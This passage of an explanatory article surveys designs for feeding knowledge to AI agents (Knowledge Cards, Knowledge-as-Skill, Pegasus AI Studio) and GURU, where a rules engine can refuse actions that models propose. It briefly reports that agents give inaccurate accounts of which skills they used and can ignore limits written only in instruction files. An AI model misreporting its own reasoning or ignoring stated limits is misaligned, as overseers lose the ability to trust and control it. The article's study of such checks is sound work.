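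*Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a separate card for each narrow concept, such as one kind of fault in a wind turbine's gearbox. The card takes its terms from an ontology, gives a source for every claim, and lists the conditions under which its reasoning no longer applies. An expert has to approve the card, and old versions stay on record so that people can later see what a decision was based on. In Ferreira's example, an agent decides whether a vibration alert justifies sending out a repair crew. If someone greased the bearing in the previous 48 hours, the vibration reading is unreliable, and the agent should refer the case to a person.

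The card gives the same reasoning in English, as a list of thresholds, and as a formal rule, so that experts and programs can check it. In the published example, the versions don't quite match. The list requires more than 15 parts per million of iron particles in the oil and a rising trend. The rule requires only the rising trend, so a bearing with 10 parts per million could satisfy the rule but not the list. The exception for recent greasing is an English phrase stored outside the rule, so a program that ran only the rule would report a fault in a freshly greased bearing. These mistakes are easy to fix, and people can find them because the card is readable. But an expert who approves the English version has not checked the rule that a program would run.

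Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, adapts the skill format to an organization's reference documents. The agent works inward:

1. It reads a short description of the whole collection and decides whether the question belongs there.
2. It reads an index with one sentence about each document or folder.
3. It reads the header of a promising document, which can list the original source, who or what produced this version, who verified it, and when it expires.
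4. It reads the full text only if the header looks relevant.

In one example, on August 14, 2026, a program converted a guide for handling system failures. A human team verified it the next day, and it expires in February 2027. These dates help only if the agent takes them into account.

Wu tested the design on 200 customer-support questions. A language model scored the answers 0.889 out of 1 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.767 reported for a similar system. Wu's design needed about four steps per question, while the other system needed 2.4. The two systems used different models and prompts, so, as Wu acknowledges, the scores don't show which design is better.

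Organizations also have to keep many copies of the same knowledge consistent. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes scientists who run large computations on shared clusters and had maintained separate instruction files for different projects and agents. The copies drifted apart. With PegasusAI Studio, the computing facility maintains one knowledge base, which the software converts into the format that each of several coding agents expects, so staff can correct an error in one place. Staff manage the platform's setup through a version-controlled repository, which lets them review changes.

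Studio also ties each agent's actions to a user's identity and permissions, and it can require the user's approval before the agent changes anything. In one case study, an agent helped rebuild the software that produced the image of the black hole M87, and the computation finished without errors after two failed runs. Thareja and colleagues say their case studies show the parts working as designed but do not measure how much effort those parts save.

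### A check that can refuse an action

All three designs improve the files, but the model still determines what to do with them. Graepel, a core member of the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, argued in 2026 that language models lack three things that a reasoner needs. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, summarize them as follows:

- a lasting record, open to inspection, of what the system treats as settled, doubtful or still open
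- a separation between what the system knows and the machinery that works on that knowledge
- an account of how it reached a conclusion that describes the real route, not a story composed afterward

Memory files can provide some of the first, because an agent can keep a list of what it has established and what it still needs to check, and an engineer can correct the list. They provide less of the second, because most of the agent's knowledge stays in the weights, together with the machinery that uses it. Hu and colleagues' results support the third complaint, at least for agents' accounts of which skills they used. Graepel's remedy is an independent component that evaluates each step against evidence, as AlphaGo's search evaluated the moves its neural network suggested.

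GURU, a system that Grosvenor and colleagues built for engineering and operations, uses language models to translate a person's request into structured records and other trained models to propose actions. A rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits and can refuse it. A validated physics program, or another validated algorithm, then makes the final decision. If an engineer changes a limit in the rules, the engine enforces the new one regardless of what the models propose, whereas a model can ignore a limit written only in an instruction file.

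Grosvenor and colleagues tested the system on simulations of airflow around aircraft shapes that it had not encountered. The share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. That improvement came from the whole workflow, of which the rules were only one part. In a separate test, they credited the symbolic layer with 13 points on a measure of how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface.

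Like guaranteed safe AI, the method suits problems where people can state exact limits on something, such as an aircraft's speed or a reactor's temperature. A rule to block bad medical advice would be much harder to write.
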